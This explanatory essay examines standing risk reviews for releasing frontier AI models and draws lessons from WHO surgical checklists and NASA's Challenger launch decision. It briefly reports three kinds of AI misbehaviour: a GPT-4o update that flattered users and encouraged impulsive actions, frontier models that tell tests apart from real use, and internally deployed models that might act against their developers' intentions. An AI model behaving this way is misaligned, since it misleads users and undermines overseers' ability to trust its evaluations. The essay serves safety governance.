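# Standing risk reviews and the decision to release frontier AI models

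## How a standing risk review works

A standing risk review is a permanent procedure for assessing the dangers of a product before and after its release. It has named reviewers and a named person who makes the decision. Surgical teams hold a very short review before an operation, space agencies hold one before a launch, medicines regulators review drugs before and after they go on sale, and software companies review new code before it goes live. Since 2023, developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have also set up reviews. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests such models, found that twelve developers had published policies on the subject.

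A standing risk review takes place because the procedure requires it, whether or not anybody is worried, unlike a commission of inquiry, which meets after something has gone wrong and disbands once it has reported. Experience in other fields suggests that more review does not always mean more caution. Some hospitals have reported fewer deaths after adopting surgical checklists, while others have reported no change, and NASA managers cleared the shuttle Challenger for its fatal launch in 1986 although engineers had objected. A review's effect depends largely on how its parts work together.

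### From trigger to record

A review can start in three ways. At a *release gate*, a product can't proceed until a review is complete and someone has approved it. A *scheduled review* falls due at a fixed interval, whether or not the organisation has released anything. A *triggered review* follows an event, such as an incident, a jump in capability or a change in how people use the model. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), which set out voluntary practices ahead of that year's AI Safety Summit, covered all three: risk assessments before development and deployment, evaluations at regular intervals after release, and a fresh assessment when a developer retrains a model or gives it new tools. Each type of review can catch problems that the others miss. Scheduled reviews are a useful backstop because a gate doesn't protect against what happens later, and a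 triggered review depends on somebody noticing the event.

The next step is to write the evidence file, which for a frontier model contains the results of tests for dangerous abilities, reports from red teams (people who try to make the model misbehave), expert forecasts, and whatever the developer has learned from earlier models in use. Someone other than the file's author should then examine it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) outlines a process in which one team inside the company writes the file, a separate team evaluates it, and the leadership decides.

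The decision rule determines which outcome follows from the file. In older industries, the rule is often a numerical limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites the American standard for aircraft, under which failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. AI companies mostly use *capability thresholds* instead, which are levels of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which stronger safeguards are required. METR found them in nine of the twelve policies. A capability threshold is a proxy for risk, because it covers what a model can do but not how many people would want to misuse it or how well their targets can defend themselves.

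Even as a proxy, a threshold has to be precise to be of much use. The UK government wanted thresholds specific enough that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. Companies seem to be a long way from that. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave every company it assessed a score below 25% on defining tolerable risk in terms that outsiders can verify.

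A person then decides, and the organisation records the decision along with the evidence, the objections and any conditions. A good record also states what will reopen the decision. In Buhl and colleagues' example, the approval covers one year of expected improvement in the tools and prompts that people build around the model, and a set amount of further training. Once either limit is reached, the developer must make the case again.

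Reviewers differ in how much power they hold over that decision. An advisory body makes a recommendation that the decider may overrule, while a body with a veto can stop the release by withholding its consent. Buhl and colleagues note that in nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must approve the operator's safety argument before granting a licence, which amounts to a veto from outside the firm. In their sketch of a review inside an AI company, the leadership makes the final decision. Advice can still influence that decision because overruling it leaves a record, though this assumes that someone outside the leadership will eventually read it.

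### Checklists and safety cases

With a checklist, the reviewer confirms that each step took place, such as whether the developer tested if the model could help with biological weapons, and whether outside testers had access and for how long. The method is quick and consistent, and an auditor can repeat it. But a product can pass every item and still be dangerous in a way the list's author did not foresee. Energy, petrochemical and transport firms long worked to fixed design rules of this kind. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules gave firms little reason to think about the safety of the whole system.

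The *safety case* came out of that criticism. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl and colleagues divide it into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and give an example for an AI model, roughly as follows. The scope is a model that anyone with a free account can use, with monitoring in place. The objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event killing at least a thousand people below one in ten million per year. The argument is one of inability: the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because it stays below a list of capability red lines. Test results and red-team reports support each claim. A reviewer can then challenge each step. The red lines may omit a route to disaster, or the model may have failed a test only because the test was poor. Gaps in a checklist may go unnoticed, but in a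 safety case the system counts as unsafe until the argument convinces the reviewer, so a gap in the reasoning counts against release.

Safety engineers have complained that AI developers adopted the term "safety case" without much of the method behind it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, observe that most AI safety cases start when the model is finished and rely on the developer having found nothing wrong with it. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that testing is only one part of the argument. They want the safety case to begin with design and continue until the system goes out of service.

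Ziosi and colleagues have a more basic doubt about safety cases, which were developed for mature technical systems. They warn that where hazards are numerous and ill-defined, a well-built argument may create a false sense of safety. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do. It therefore seems sensible to use the checklist for steps that everyone agrees are necessary, and the safety case for the harder question of whether those steps are enough.

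### Residual and marginal risk

"Safe enough" can refer to two different quantities. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after accounting for safeguards such as refusals, automatic filters, monitoring, access limits, and security against theft. *Marginal risk* is the risk that a release adds to what other available systems already pose. A model with weak safeguards has a high residual risk, but its marginal risk may be close to zero if a rival model with the same abilities is already free to download.

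There is good reason to consider how much risk a model adds to what already exists. Holding back a model does little for public safety if it only reproduces abilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes this point about models whose parameters anyone can download. European transport regulation similarly requires a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art.

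The problem with using marginal risk is the choice of baseline. A railway engineer compares a new signalling system with one whose accident record is known. An AI developer may compare a new model with unaided human performance, its own previous model, or a competitor's product that is a few months old and has hardly any record. If each release only has to be about as risky as the last, the total risk can grow through a series of small increases. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of exponential growth. For example, if fifteen releases each added 5% to the existing risk, the total would more than double. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out a further problem with including models that competitors are *expected* to release in the baseline: each company could then behave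 recklessly on the ground that the others will. Marginal risk is therefore reasonable to measure, but it is a poor sole criterion for release unless the baseline stays fixed.

### Why frontier AI is hard to review

A developer has to test a language model after training to find out what it can do, because nobody designs into it abilities such as finding flaws in banking software. The tests are more likely to understate the model's abilities than to exaggerate them. Testers may allow the model less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than later users will have, which is known as under-elicitation. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, frontier models also increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence than it once was.

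*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) places dangers on a single scale of severity and treats the highest level that any test detects as the result of testing. The paper assumes that tests never detect a danger beyond the model's true ability, so the result can understate that ability but not overstate it. If the tests are equally sensitive all along the scale, with sensitivity *k*, the chance of detecting that a model has crossed a threshold is 1 − exp(−*kd*), where *d* is how far past the threshold the model is. This chance is zero at the moment of crossing and reaches 80% when *kd* is about 1.6. Reviewers will therefore tend to learn of a crossing late, and the delay shrinks only if the developer has invested in sensitive tests around the threshold. The UK government suggested a partial remedy, which is to set a lower warning threshold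 that calls for action before the model reaches the one that matters.

An AI product also changes after its release is approved. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating AI risk continuously, treats risk as something that shifts with data, computing resources and conditions of use, not as a fixed property of a model. A mild but well-documented example is GPT-4o, which powered OpenAI's ChatGPT in April 2025. Commenting on OpenAI's own post-mortem, the programmer Simon Willison noted that the model had received five major updates since its launch (Willison, 2025). One of them, released on 25 April, made the model flatter its users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Even a thorough review of the original GPT-4o could not have covered behaviour that a later update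 introduced.

Models are often used before their public release. *Internal deployment* means making a model available only within the organisation that developed it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to be deployed this way first, because a company gains most by using them for its own research. They found that such use apparently has no governance. This is in some tension with older advice from the UK government, which listed internal use among the small-scale steps that let a developer notice harm before it spreads. That advice is sound for the risk that members of the public misuse a model. It is much less reassuring for the risk that the model itself acts against its developer's intentions, and a review at public release comes too late for that risk, because the model may already have worked on the code and systems from which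 its successors will come.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that one model in ten is dangerous, and that a test flags 80% of dangerous models and passes 90% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and the test flags 80 of them and passes 20. The other 900 are safe, and the test passes 810 of them and flags 90.

Of 1,000 models, 830 pass, and 20 of those are dangerous. The probability that a model that has passed is dangerous is therefore 0.02/0.83, or about 2.4%, down from 10% before the test. But developers release many models. If twelve pass and are released, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 1 − (0.81/0.83)^12, or about 25%. A test that caught 95% of dangerous models would reduce this to about 7%.

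The calculation assumes that the twelve cases are independent. They probably are not, because the models come from one company, which builds them by similar methods and evaluates them with the same test. Dangerous releases would then tend to cluster, which would raise both the chance of having none and the chance of having several.

Of the 170 flagged models, 90 are safe, so more than half of the alarms are false even with a fairly good test. A team that has seen several false alarms will find it easy to explain away the next one.

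### Who has to prove what

Real tests seldom give a clear pass or fail. The *burden of proof* determines which side must make its case when the evidence is unclear. One organisation may release a model unless someone shows that it is dangerous, while another may hold it back unless someone shows that it is safe. Both would make the same decision if the evidence clearly pointed to danger or to safety, but if it were inconclusive, the first would release the model and the second would hold it back.

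In the same illustration, the evidence might be inconclusive for 40 of 100 models, 36 of them safe and 4 dangerous. A policy of "release unless shown dangerous" would release all 40. "Hold unless shown safe" would stop the 4 dangerous models but delay the 36 safe ones, or nine for each dangerous one. On these figures, holding is the better policy if a dangerous release does more than nine times as much damage as a needless delay. Releasing a model that helps with a biological weapon plainly would, but releasing one with a minor fault in tone may well not.

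In practice, many results are also inconclusive. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that its pre-set capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it anticipated. Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but the company could not establish whether they had passed it. Its example of this "zone of ambiguity" was biology, where its models pass most of the tests that are quick and easy to run. Once a model passes them, these tests can no longer serve as simple evidence that it is harmless, but they don't show that it could guide a novice through laboratory work. Settling that takes slow and expensive trials with people. Anthropic reports that in these cases it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

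As an option between full release and refusal, a developer can release a model to a few users, or with tighter monitoring, and gather evidence while the decision is still reversible. It loses this option once anyone can download the model. If a procedure doesn't specify where the burden of proof lies, the organisation decides that in practice by what it does when the launch date arrives and the results are still unclear.

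### How a review adds caution or removes it

The most obvious benefit of a review is that it makes developers produce evidence. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that OpenAI had not tested the April 2025 update for sycophancy, even though its published rules for model behaviour told its models not to be sycophantic. If the release review had required the result of a sycophancy test, someone would have had to provide it or explain why it was missing.

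A review also gives staff a place to raise doubts. A junior engineer with a worry may not know whom to tell, or may not want to be the one who delays a launch, and objecting is easier in a meeting where objections are expected. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* went further and provided for staff to report breaches anonymously to a designated officer. Naming a responsible person, such as that officer, also encourages caution, because someone whose name will be on the record has a reason to read the file before signing it.

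A standing review can also weaken scrutiny. Testers may assume that reviewers will catch what they missed, while reviewers trust the testers and the executive relies on the signatures of both, so nobody takes responsibility. The way organisations behave suggests that adding reviewers can make each of them less careful, though this effect has not been measured in AI companies. People may also start filling in forms instead of exercising judgement. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", a term Feakins and colleagues use for safety cases that merely confirm what a developer already believes.

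Perhaps worst of all, a review can end up endorsing a decision the company has already made. The more committed the company is to a launch, the more it tends to treat a favourable result as permission and an unfavourable one as a detail to be managed. A milder version of this happened with the GPT-4o update. The newsletter item *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that some testers said the model seemed slightly "off", but favourable results from A/B tests, in which different users receive different versions, persuaded the company to go ahead. The company had heard the testers' doubts, but they were not enough to block the launch. Afterwards, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*, OpenAI said that it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, as it would other safety risks.

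## Surgical safety checklists

A company that releases a few AI models a year can't easily tell whether its reviews make the releases safer. Surgery is common enough that researchers can compare deaths and complications with and without a review. They have done this for a one-page, 19-item checklist that the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced in 2008 and that the operating team works through aloud. In the best-known study, deaths fell by almost half after hospitals adopted the checklist, but in a much larger study they barely changed.

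### The three pauses

The *sign in* takes place before anaesthesia and needs at least a nurse and the anaesthetist. They confirm the patient's identity, the operation and consent, with the patient if possible. They also check that the surgeon has marked the site and that the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, is working, and go over allergies, breathing problems and the risk of losing more than half a litre of blood. In its implementation manual, WHO (2009) explains that surgeons don't always tell their colleagues about the risk of heavy bleeding, so an anaesthetist who doesn't know the risk should ask before the operation begins.

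The whole team stops for the *time out* just before the first incision. Everyone present, including students, gives their name and role unless they already know one another. The surgeon, anaesthetist and nurse each confirm the patient, the operation and the site. The surgeon then describes the critical steps and the expected duration and blood loss, the anaesthetist raises any concerns about the patient, and the nurses report on sterility and equipment. The team also confirms that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour. At the *sign out*, before the patient leaves the theatre, a nurse states aloud which operation the team performed and confirms that the sponge and instrument counts are complete and any specimens are correctly labelled. The team then discusses the patient's recovery.

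One person, often a nurse, coordinates the checklist. According to WHO, the coordinator "can and should prevent the team from progressing" until the team has dealt with each step. Each pause is therefore a small release gate, at which a nurse may stop a surgeon from proceeding. WHO concedes that this may irritate colleagues and advises hospitals to choose the coordinator with care. If no pulse oximeter is available, the surgeon and anaesthetist should consider postponing the operation, but in an emergency the team may agree to go ahead to save a life or a limb.

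Alberta Health Services, the Canadian province's health authority, treats a surgical safety checklist as complete when the surgical team determines that it has done all three parts and documents them. Nobody outside the team has to approve it. Because the team reviews its own work, the procedure is quick, but the record is only as reliable as the team that fills it in.

### Two conflicting results

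*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients who had surgery before their hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 who had it afterwards. The eight hospitals included ones in Seattle, London and Ifakara, in rural Tanzania. Deaths in hospital within 30 days fell from 1.5% of patients to 0.8%, or from roughly 56 deaths to 32, and major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Complications fell in both rich and poor countries. The evidence that deaths fell came mostly from the poorer countries, where the rate went from 2.1% to 1.0%. In the four hospitals in rich countries it went from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that could easily be chance.

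The cause of the improvement is less clear, because the hospitals received more than the checklist. The researchers first told each local leader where care was falling short, then supplied training materials and visited every site. Three hospitals changed where they gave antibiotics, and across all eight the share of patients who got them on time rose from 56% to 83%. At one of the hospitals in rich countries, teams completed all six tracked safety steps in about 94% of operations both before and after the checklist's introduction, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Formal team briefings, which were new to all eight hospitals, may explain that drop, but so may something unrelated to the checklist. The researchers did not measure how faithfully teams held the briefings.

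The United Kingdom, Ireland, Jordan and the Philippines already had national checklist programmes when the study's results came out, according to Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009). Atul Gawande, the study's senior author, urged other countries to adopt the checklist quickly. *Surgical checklists* (2013), a paper on the human side of their use, still described the evaluations as "overwhelmingly positive".

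A harder test came from Ontario, where the health ministry required hospitals to report publicly, from July 2010, how often they used a checklist. Nearly every hospital adopted one within about two years. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations at each of 101 hospitals during a three-month period before it adopted a checklist and a three-month period after, covering more than 215,000 procedures. The risk of death, adjusted for differences between patients, fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the risk of complications fell from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

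The checklist may still have helped, since the figures are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. If the observed difference was real, about 64 deaths were avoided in three months, which would easily justify a short conversation before each operation. But the figures rule out the fall of almost half that had persuaded governments to act.

### Why the studies disagree

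A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the checklist's effect from the effects of other changes made at the same time. Haynes and colleagues kept their study under a year to limit such changes, and found no shift in the types of operation that could explain the result. The Hawthorne effect, in which people perform better because they know they are being studied, was harder to exclude. The result was the same whether or not a data collector was in the operating theatre, but all the staff knew that their hospital had joined a WHO project.

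Selective publication may also have inflated the early results. Six Ontario hospitals had significantly fewer complications after adopting the checklist, and three had significantly more. Researchers at the six could have reported a success in good faith, while those at the other three would have had less reason to publish. Urbach and colleagues included nearly all the province's hospitals, so their result doesn't depend on who chose to publish.

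The Ontario study was also a before-and-after comparison, though, and answering the question required a randomised trial. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reported one from Norway with a *stepped-wedge* design, in which every unit eventually adopts the checklist, but at staggered times and in random order. Five surgical specialties in two hospitals started three to four weeks apart. For part of the trial, only some units were using the checklist, so the researchers could separate its effect from a general improvement over time.

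Complications fell from 19.9% without the checklist to 11.5% with it, and the average hospital stay fell from 7.8 days to 7.0. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which was not statistically significant. The 11.5% figure covers only operations in which the team completed all three parts of the checklist. Including the 820 others raises it to 12.4%, which is the fairer number. The mix of patients also changed, with orthopaedic operations making up 33% of those without the checklist and 55% of those with it. After adjustment for specialty, age, general health and other factors, the odds of a complication were still nearly twice as high without the checklist. That is the strongest evidence in its favour, but with only five units, an unrelated change in one or two could have altered the result considerably.

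Low baseline risk is often used to explain the Ontario result, but it does not fully explain it. About 61% of the operations there were day surgery and a fifth were on eyes, so there were fewer deaths to prevent. But among patients who stayed in hospital, the risk of death before the checklist was 1.71%, slightly above the rate in Haynes's eight hospitals, and it fell only to 1.58%. Emergency patients, who were at far higher risk, also showed no significant improvement.

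Short follow-up doesn't account for much either. Three months may be too little for a team to change its habits, but Urbach and colleagues got similar results with longer and shorter periods, and Haynes and colleagues began collecting their second set of data in the first week of use. Data quality is a bigger concern for complications than for deaths, because the Ontario study used administrative records, which miss some complications but are much less likely to miss a death.

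The remaining possible explanation for the different results is how hospitals introduced the checklist. Ontario required no formal team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals reported some special programme or education. In Norway, members of the project team coached staff in the operating theatres and put compliance rates on posters outside. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) thought this kind of structured introduction was the likely reason for the Norwegian success. Longwoods, a Canadian health-care publisher, published a sharper reply to the Ontario study. The reply's writers were "troubled by the methodology and conclusions" and feared that the study would harm patients. One of them had helped to introduce the checklist in every province.

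### Recorded and real compliance

Many of the checklist's defenders suspected that Ontario's teams had filled in the form without having the conversation it was meant to prompt. Hospitals reported their own compliance, usually through a nurse who decided whether the team had completed the checklist, and the ministry published each hospital's figures. Hospitals therefore had a reason to report high compliance and little risk of being contradicted. Compliance figures are very different where researchers recorded the checklist's parts or steps separately.

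| Hospitals | What the figure covers | Share of operations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario, after June 2010 | Checklist used, as reported by the hospital | 98% or more | Urbach and colleagues |
| Two hospitals in Norway | All three parts completed | 73% | Haugen and colleagues |
| Eight pilot hospitals, after adoption | Six selected safety steps all carried out | 57% | Haynes and colleagues |
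| One hospital in the Netherlands | Checklist fully completed | 39% | Urbach and colleagues |

These measures differ, since a team can use a checklist without finishing it. Still, it is hard to believe that a whole province without compulsory training did so much better than Norwegian teams with a coach in the room. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health wrote the editorial accompanying the Ontario study, and The Hospitalist reported on it in *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

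At the Dutch hospital, the odds of death fell only for patients whose teams had completed the whole checklist, and patients whose teams had skipped it did worse than patients had before its introduction. This does not show that fuller compliance would have saved lives. Urbach and colleagues think selection explains much of the difference, because a team trying to save a patient who is bleeding to death is more likely to skip the checklist, and that patient is also more likely to die.

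The Norwegian data show a similar pattern. *Causal Analysis of World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation Quality* (Haugen, Wæhle et al., 2019) re-examined three of the five specialties. When teams skipped the checklist entirely, they gave antibiotics too late, after the incision, in 33% of operations, compared with 12.5% before the checklist was introduced. Teams had usually given antibiotics on time without a checklist, so skipping it can't explain the increase. These were probably unusual operations or unusually hurried teams.

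The same analysis better supports the modest claim that the checklist works partly by making routine steps more reliable. With the checklist in use, the share of patients who received antibiotics before the incision rose from 54.5% to 63.1%, and surgical infections fell from 7.4% to 3.6%. The evidence for a deeper change in how teams behave is weaker. Haugen and colleagues expected the safety culture to improve but did not find that it had, although staff reported that they could handle complex situations better.

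It is plausible that surgical teams in Ontario weren't really carrying out the checklist, but supporters can use that explanation to dismiss any disappointing result. Observing the teams is a way to check. AHRQ's *Appendix I. Checklist Observation Tool and FAQs* gives hospitals a form on which an observer marks each item that the team actually discussed, so they can at least tell whether a checklist failed or nobody used it.

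Later reviews have not settled the argument. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* (2016), a review of 25 studies, found that checklists did not consistently reduce adverse events after surgery. On the present evidence, checklists probably reduce complications when hospitals introduce them with coaching and feedback. It is unclear whether they reduce deaths in well-equipped hospitals. A government that makes checklists compulsory but relies on self-reports shouldn't expect much improvement.

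### What carries over to AI releases

The fixed pause is the easiest part of the surgical checklist for AI companies to adopt. A company can require the people who built, tested and secured a model to stop at a set point and state their concerns aloud before anyone approves the release. If each person is asked in turn, a junior tester doesn't have to decide whether to interrupt. The company also has to give someone the coordinator's power to hold a release, and back them when they use it, because the GPT-4o launch showed that speaking up is not enough. It should also have an observer sit in on some reviews, since a signed form is poor evidence that the discussion took place.

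AI companies cannot learn from results as hospitals did with the checklist, because they make too few releases. Haynes and colleagues planned for about 500 patients per hospital in each phase so that they could detect a fall of one fifth in complications, and no AI company has nearly that many releases. Suppose that one release in ten is dangerous and that a new review halves the risk. The chance of seeing no dangerous release in twelve independent releases is then 28% without the review and 54% with it, so a clean record would be only weak evidence that a company used the review.

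Surgery's hazards are also familiar. Doctors knew about infection, heavy bleeding and operations on the wrong side of the body long before WHO wrote its checklist, and most of the harm shows up in one patient within weeks. Even so, the checklist may reduce only the complications it targets. *The Creation of a Pediatric Surgical Checklist for Adult Providers* (2023), a review of earlier work, reports that it lowered rates of those complications but not of blood clots in the deep veins, which it does not target. That limit matters more for an AI developer, who knows far less about which hazards to list.

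The surgical pause also causes little delay. Haugen and colleagues found no significant increase in the length of operations or in the total time patients spent in the theatre, and the operation usually goes ahead once the team has fixed whatever was missing. The person who has to stop an AI model's release faces a much harder decision, because the review may delay the model by weeks.

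## NASA flight readiness reviews

Before each space shuttle launch, NASA held a *flight readiness review*, a series of meetings at which contractors and managers certified that every part of the vehicle was fit to fly. Stopping a launch meant a delay of at least a day and sometimes months, whereas a surgical team can pause for a minute and then carry on. NASA lost two shuttles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, along with the seven people aboard each. Both had passed their reviews, even though people inside the programme had known about the faults for years.

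### The chain of approval

The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) describes a review that moved up through four levels of management. At the lowest, Level IV, contractors certified in writing that the parts they built were ready. Project managers at NASA's centres reviewed those parts at Level III, and the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama was responsible for the booster rockets. The shuttle programme manager in Texas ran Level II. About two weeks before launch, the agency's head of space flight chaired the Level I review, a conference of senior managers and contractors.

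A Mission Management Team took charge 48 hours before launch. It met a day before launch to settle open items, and NASA encouraged staff to report new concerns until liftoff. Managers also polled the people responsible for each part of the vehicle, who were supposed to answer "go" or "no-go" and, as Commission member General Donald Kutyna remarked, could not answer "maybe".

NASA could also waive its own requirements. Its rules required a critical system to survive one failure and still let the crew end the mission safely. A part with no reliable backup broke that rule and needed a waiver from Levels II and I. If a problem came up later in a critical part, a *launch constraint* barred the next launch until engineers had fixed the problem or had good reason to think it would not recur.

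NASA used both procedures for the boosters. Each booster was a stack of steel segments, with two rubber O-rings in each joint to keep hot gas from escaping. Tests showed that the joint opened slightly under pressure, so the second ring might not seal if the first one failed. Marshall stopped counting the second ring as a full backup in December 1982, and headquarters signed the waiver the following March, a week before the next launch.

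In July 1985, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint because the first O-ring in one joint had failed to seal and hot gas had eroded the second. He then waived it for six consecutive flights. NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to Level II, but the Rogers Commission found that neither the programme manager nor headquarters knew about this one.

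By the time Challenger flew, Marshall's tracking system no longer showed the constraint as open. Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had asked in December 1985 to close the O-ring problem, although its engineers were still looking for a solution. The Thiokol engineer who drafted the request explained, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall staff marked the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch. Mulloy said this was an error and that he had meant to keep the problem open. The papers from Challenger's readiness reviews do not mention the O-ring problem.

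### The night before Challenger

On 27 January, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at the planned launch time the next morning. No shuttle had flown with its O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C). Rubber stiffens in the cold, and Thiokol's engineers feared that the first ring would move too slowly to seal the joint when the booster ignited. The joint had to seal in well under a second. The engineers had measured the effect of cold the year before by pulling metal plates away from an O-ring to imitate an opening joint. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when they ended the test.

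Thiokol presented its concerns to NASA by telephone at 8.45 that evening. Robert Lund, its vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled". Mulloy objected that no launch rule set a minimum joint temperature, and that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. By his own account, he may also have said that such a limit could delay the launch until April.

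Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, said it was time for a management decision and asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers then made the decision without the engineers. When they rejoined the call at about 11 pm, they said the data were inconclusive and recommended launching. They had agreed that the first ring could survive three times the worst erosion so far and that the second would seal if the first did not, although NASA had officially stopped counting on that backup three years earlier.

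Marshall's managers had some grounds for doubting the original advice. Soot had also got past O-rings on a flight at 75°F, and Boisjoly admitted he couldn't quantify the effect of cold. Hardy said he would not launch against Thiokol's recommendation, so in principle the contractor could still have stopped the launch. But Thiokol's managers had come to believe that they needed proof to do so. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," Lund testified, whereas in earlier reviews Thiokol always had to show that it was ready. This reversal of the burden of proof decided the outcome, because damaged rings had held on earlier flights and nobody could prove that the next ones would fail. Under the usual rule, inconclusive data would have been a reason to delay the launch.

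Lund and Boisjoly both had reason to blame NASA, but something similar happened with another contractor the next morning. Rockwell, which built the orbiter that carried the crew, worried that ice on the launch structures might strike the orbiter. Its representatives told NASA that they could not assure a safe flight. NASA's managers didn't take this as a "no-go" and went ahead with the launch. The Rogers Commission agreed that Rockwell's advice was ambiguous and found that ice did not cause the accident. It still criticised NASA for appearing to make a contractor prove that the launch was unsafe.

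The O-ring objections never reached the people who made the final decision. Near the end of the call, Marshall's shuttle manager asked whether anyone disagreed with Thiokol's new recommendation, and nobody spoke. He and Mulloy then telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager, about the weather facing the booster recovery ships. They did not mention the O-rings, which Mulloy regarded as a resolved Level III matter. Challenger launched at 11.38 am and broke apart 73 seconds later. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts. That is plausible, although the officials who told the Commission so already knew that seven people had died.

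### The flights left out of the comparison

That night, the managers compared the temperatures of flights on which the O-rings had been damaged. On seven flights, hot gas had reached the rings in the field joints, which connect the booster segments. The joint temperatures at launch were 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F, with no obvious link between damage and cold. But all sixteen flights on which inspectors had found the field joints undamaged had launched at 66°F or above.

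The table uses the Rogers Commission's flight records. It leaves out one warm flight whose boosters sank at sea before anyone could inspect them.

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights inspected | Flights with field-joint damage | Flights with field- or nozzle-joint damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 19 | 3 | 10 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven with field-joint damage would be about 1 in 250. The pattern is much weaker when nozzle-joint damage is also counted, with the chance rising to about 1 in 9, but Challenger's failure was in a field joint.

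The link between cold and joint damage remains when the comparison is limited to flights whose field joints were leak-tested at a higher pressure. NASA checked the joints with pressurised air and raised the pressure for the field joints in February 1984, which could blow holes in the putty that protected the rings. All four cold flights came after that change, so the higher pressure could also have contributed to their damage. Among the fifteen flights tested at the higher pressure, hot gas reached the field joints on all four cold flights and on two of the eleven warm ones.

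Only four earlier flights had been cold, and none was close to the 31°F that the Commission later listed for Challenger's joints, so a complete plot couldn't have shown that a joint would fail at that temperature. But it would have shown that damage was more frequent on colder flights and that NASA was about to launch at a much lower temperature than on any of them. Any file of incidents that leaves out the occasions when nothing went wrong can hide a trend like this.

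### Normalisation of deviance

The designers had not expected hot gas to reach the O-rings. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, it burned 0.053 inches into one, but NASA did not raise this at the next flight's review. By 1984, Thiokol had calculated that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches and had shown in the laboratory that a ring could seal with 0.095 inches missing. NASA accepted this margin of about 5%. In April 1985, a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches. NASA blamed the leak test, raised the test pressure for that joint too, and continued to fly.

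The warnings also became weaker as they moved up NASA's hierarchy. In February 1985, after the coldest launch yet, Marshall's managers received an 18-page briefing that said low temperatures made gas more likely to get past the first ring. Headquarters received a one-page chart that rated the risk acceptable and left out temperature. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, because each safe return made managers more willing to take the same risk again.

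The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the *normalisation of deviance* in her book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published ten years after the accident. In her account, engineers noticed an anomaly, studied it and judged it tolerable. When the next flight returned safely, that judgement became the standard for assessing the next anomaly. Nobody had to decide to risk the crew's lives, because people believed they were following the rules. The work was also divided among many groups, so few people could see the whole pattern.

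AIChE's *Self evaluation tool*, chemical industry guidance based on the Columbia accident, uses the term more narrowly, for limits that people consciously violate without anything bad happening. Vaughan's version is harder for a review to detect, because checking whether people followed the procedure won't reveal that the procedure itself has come to allow too much.

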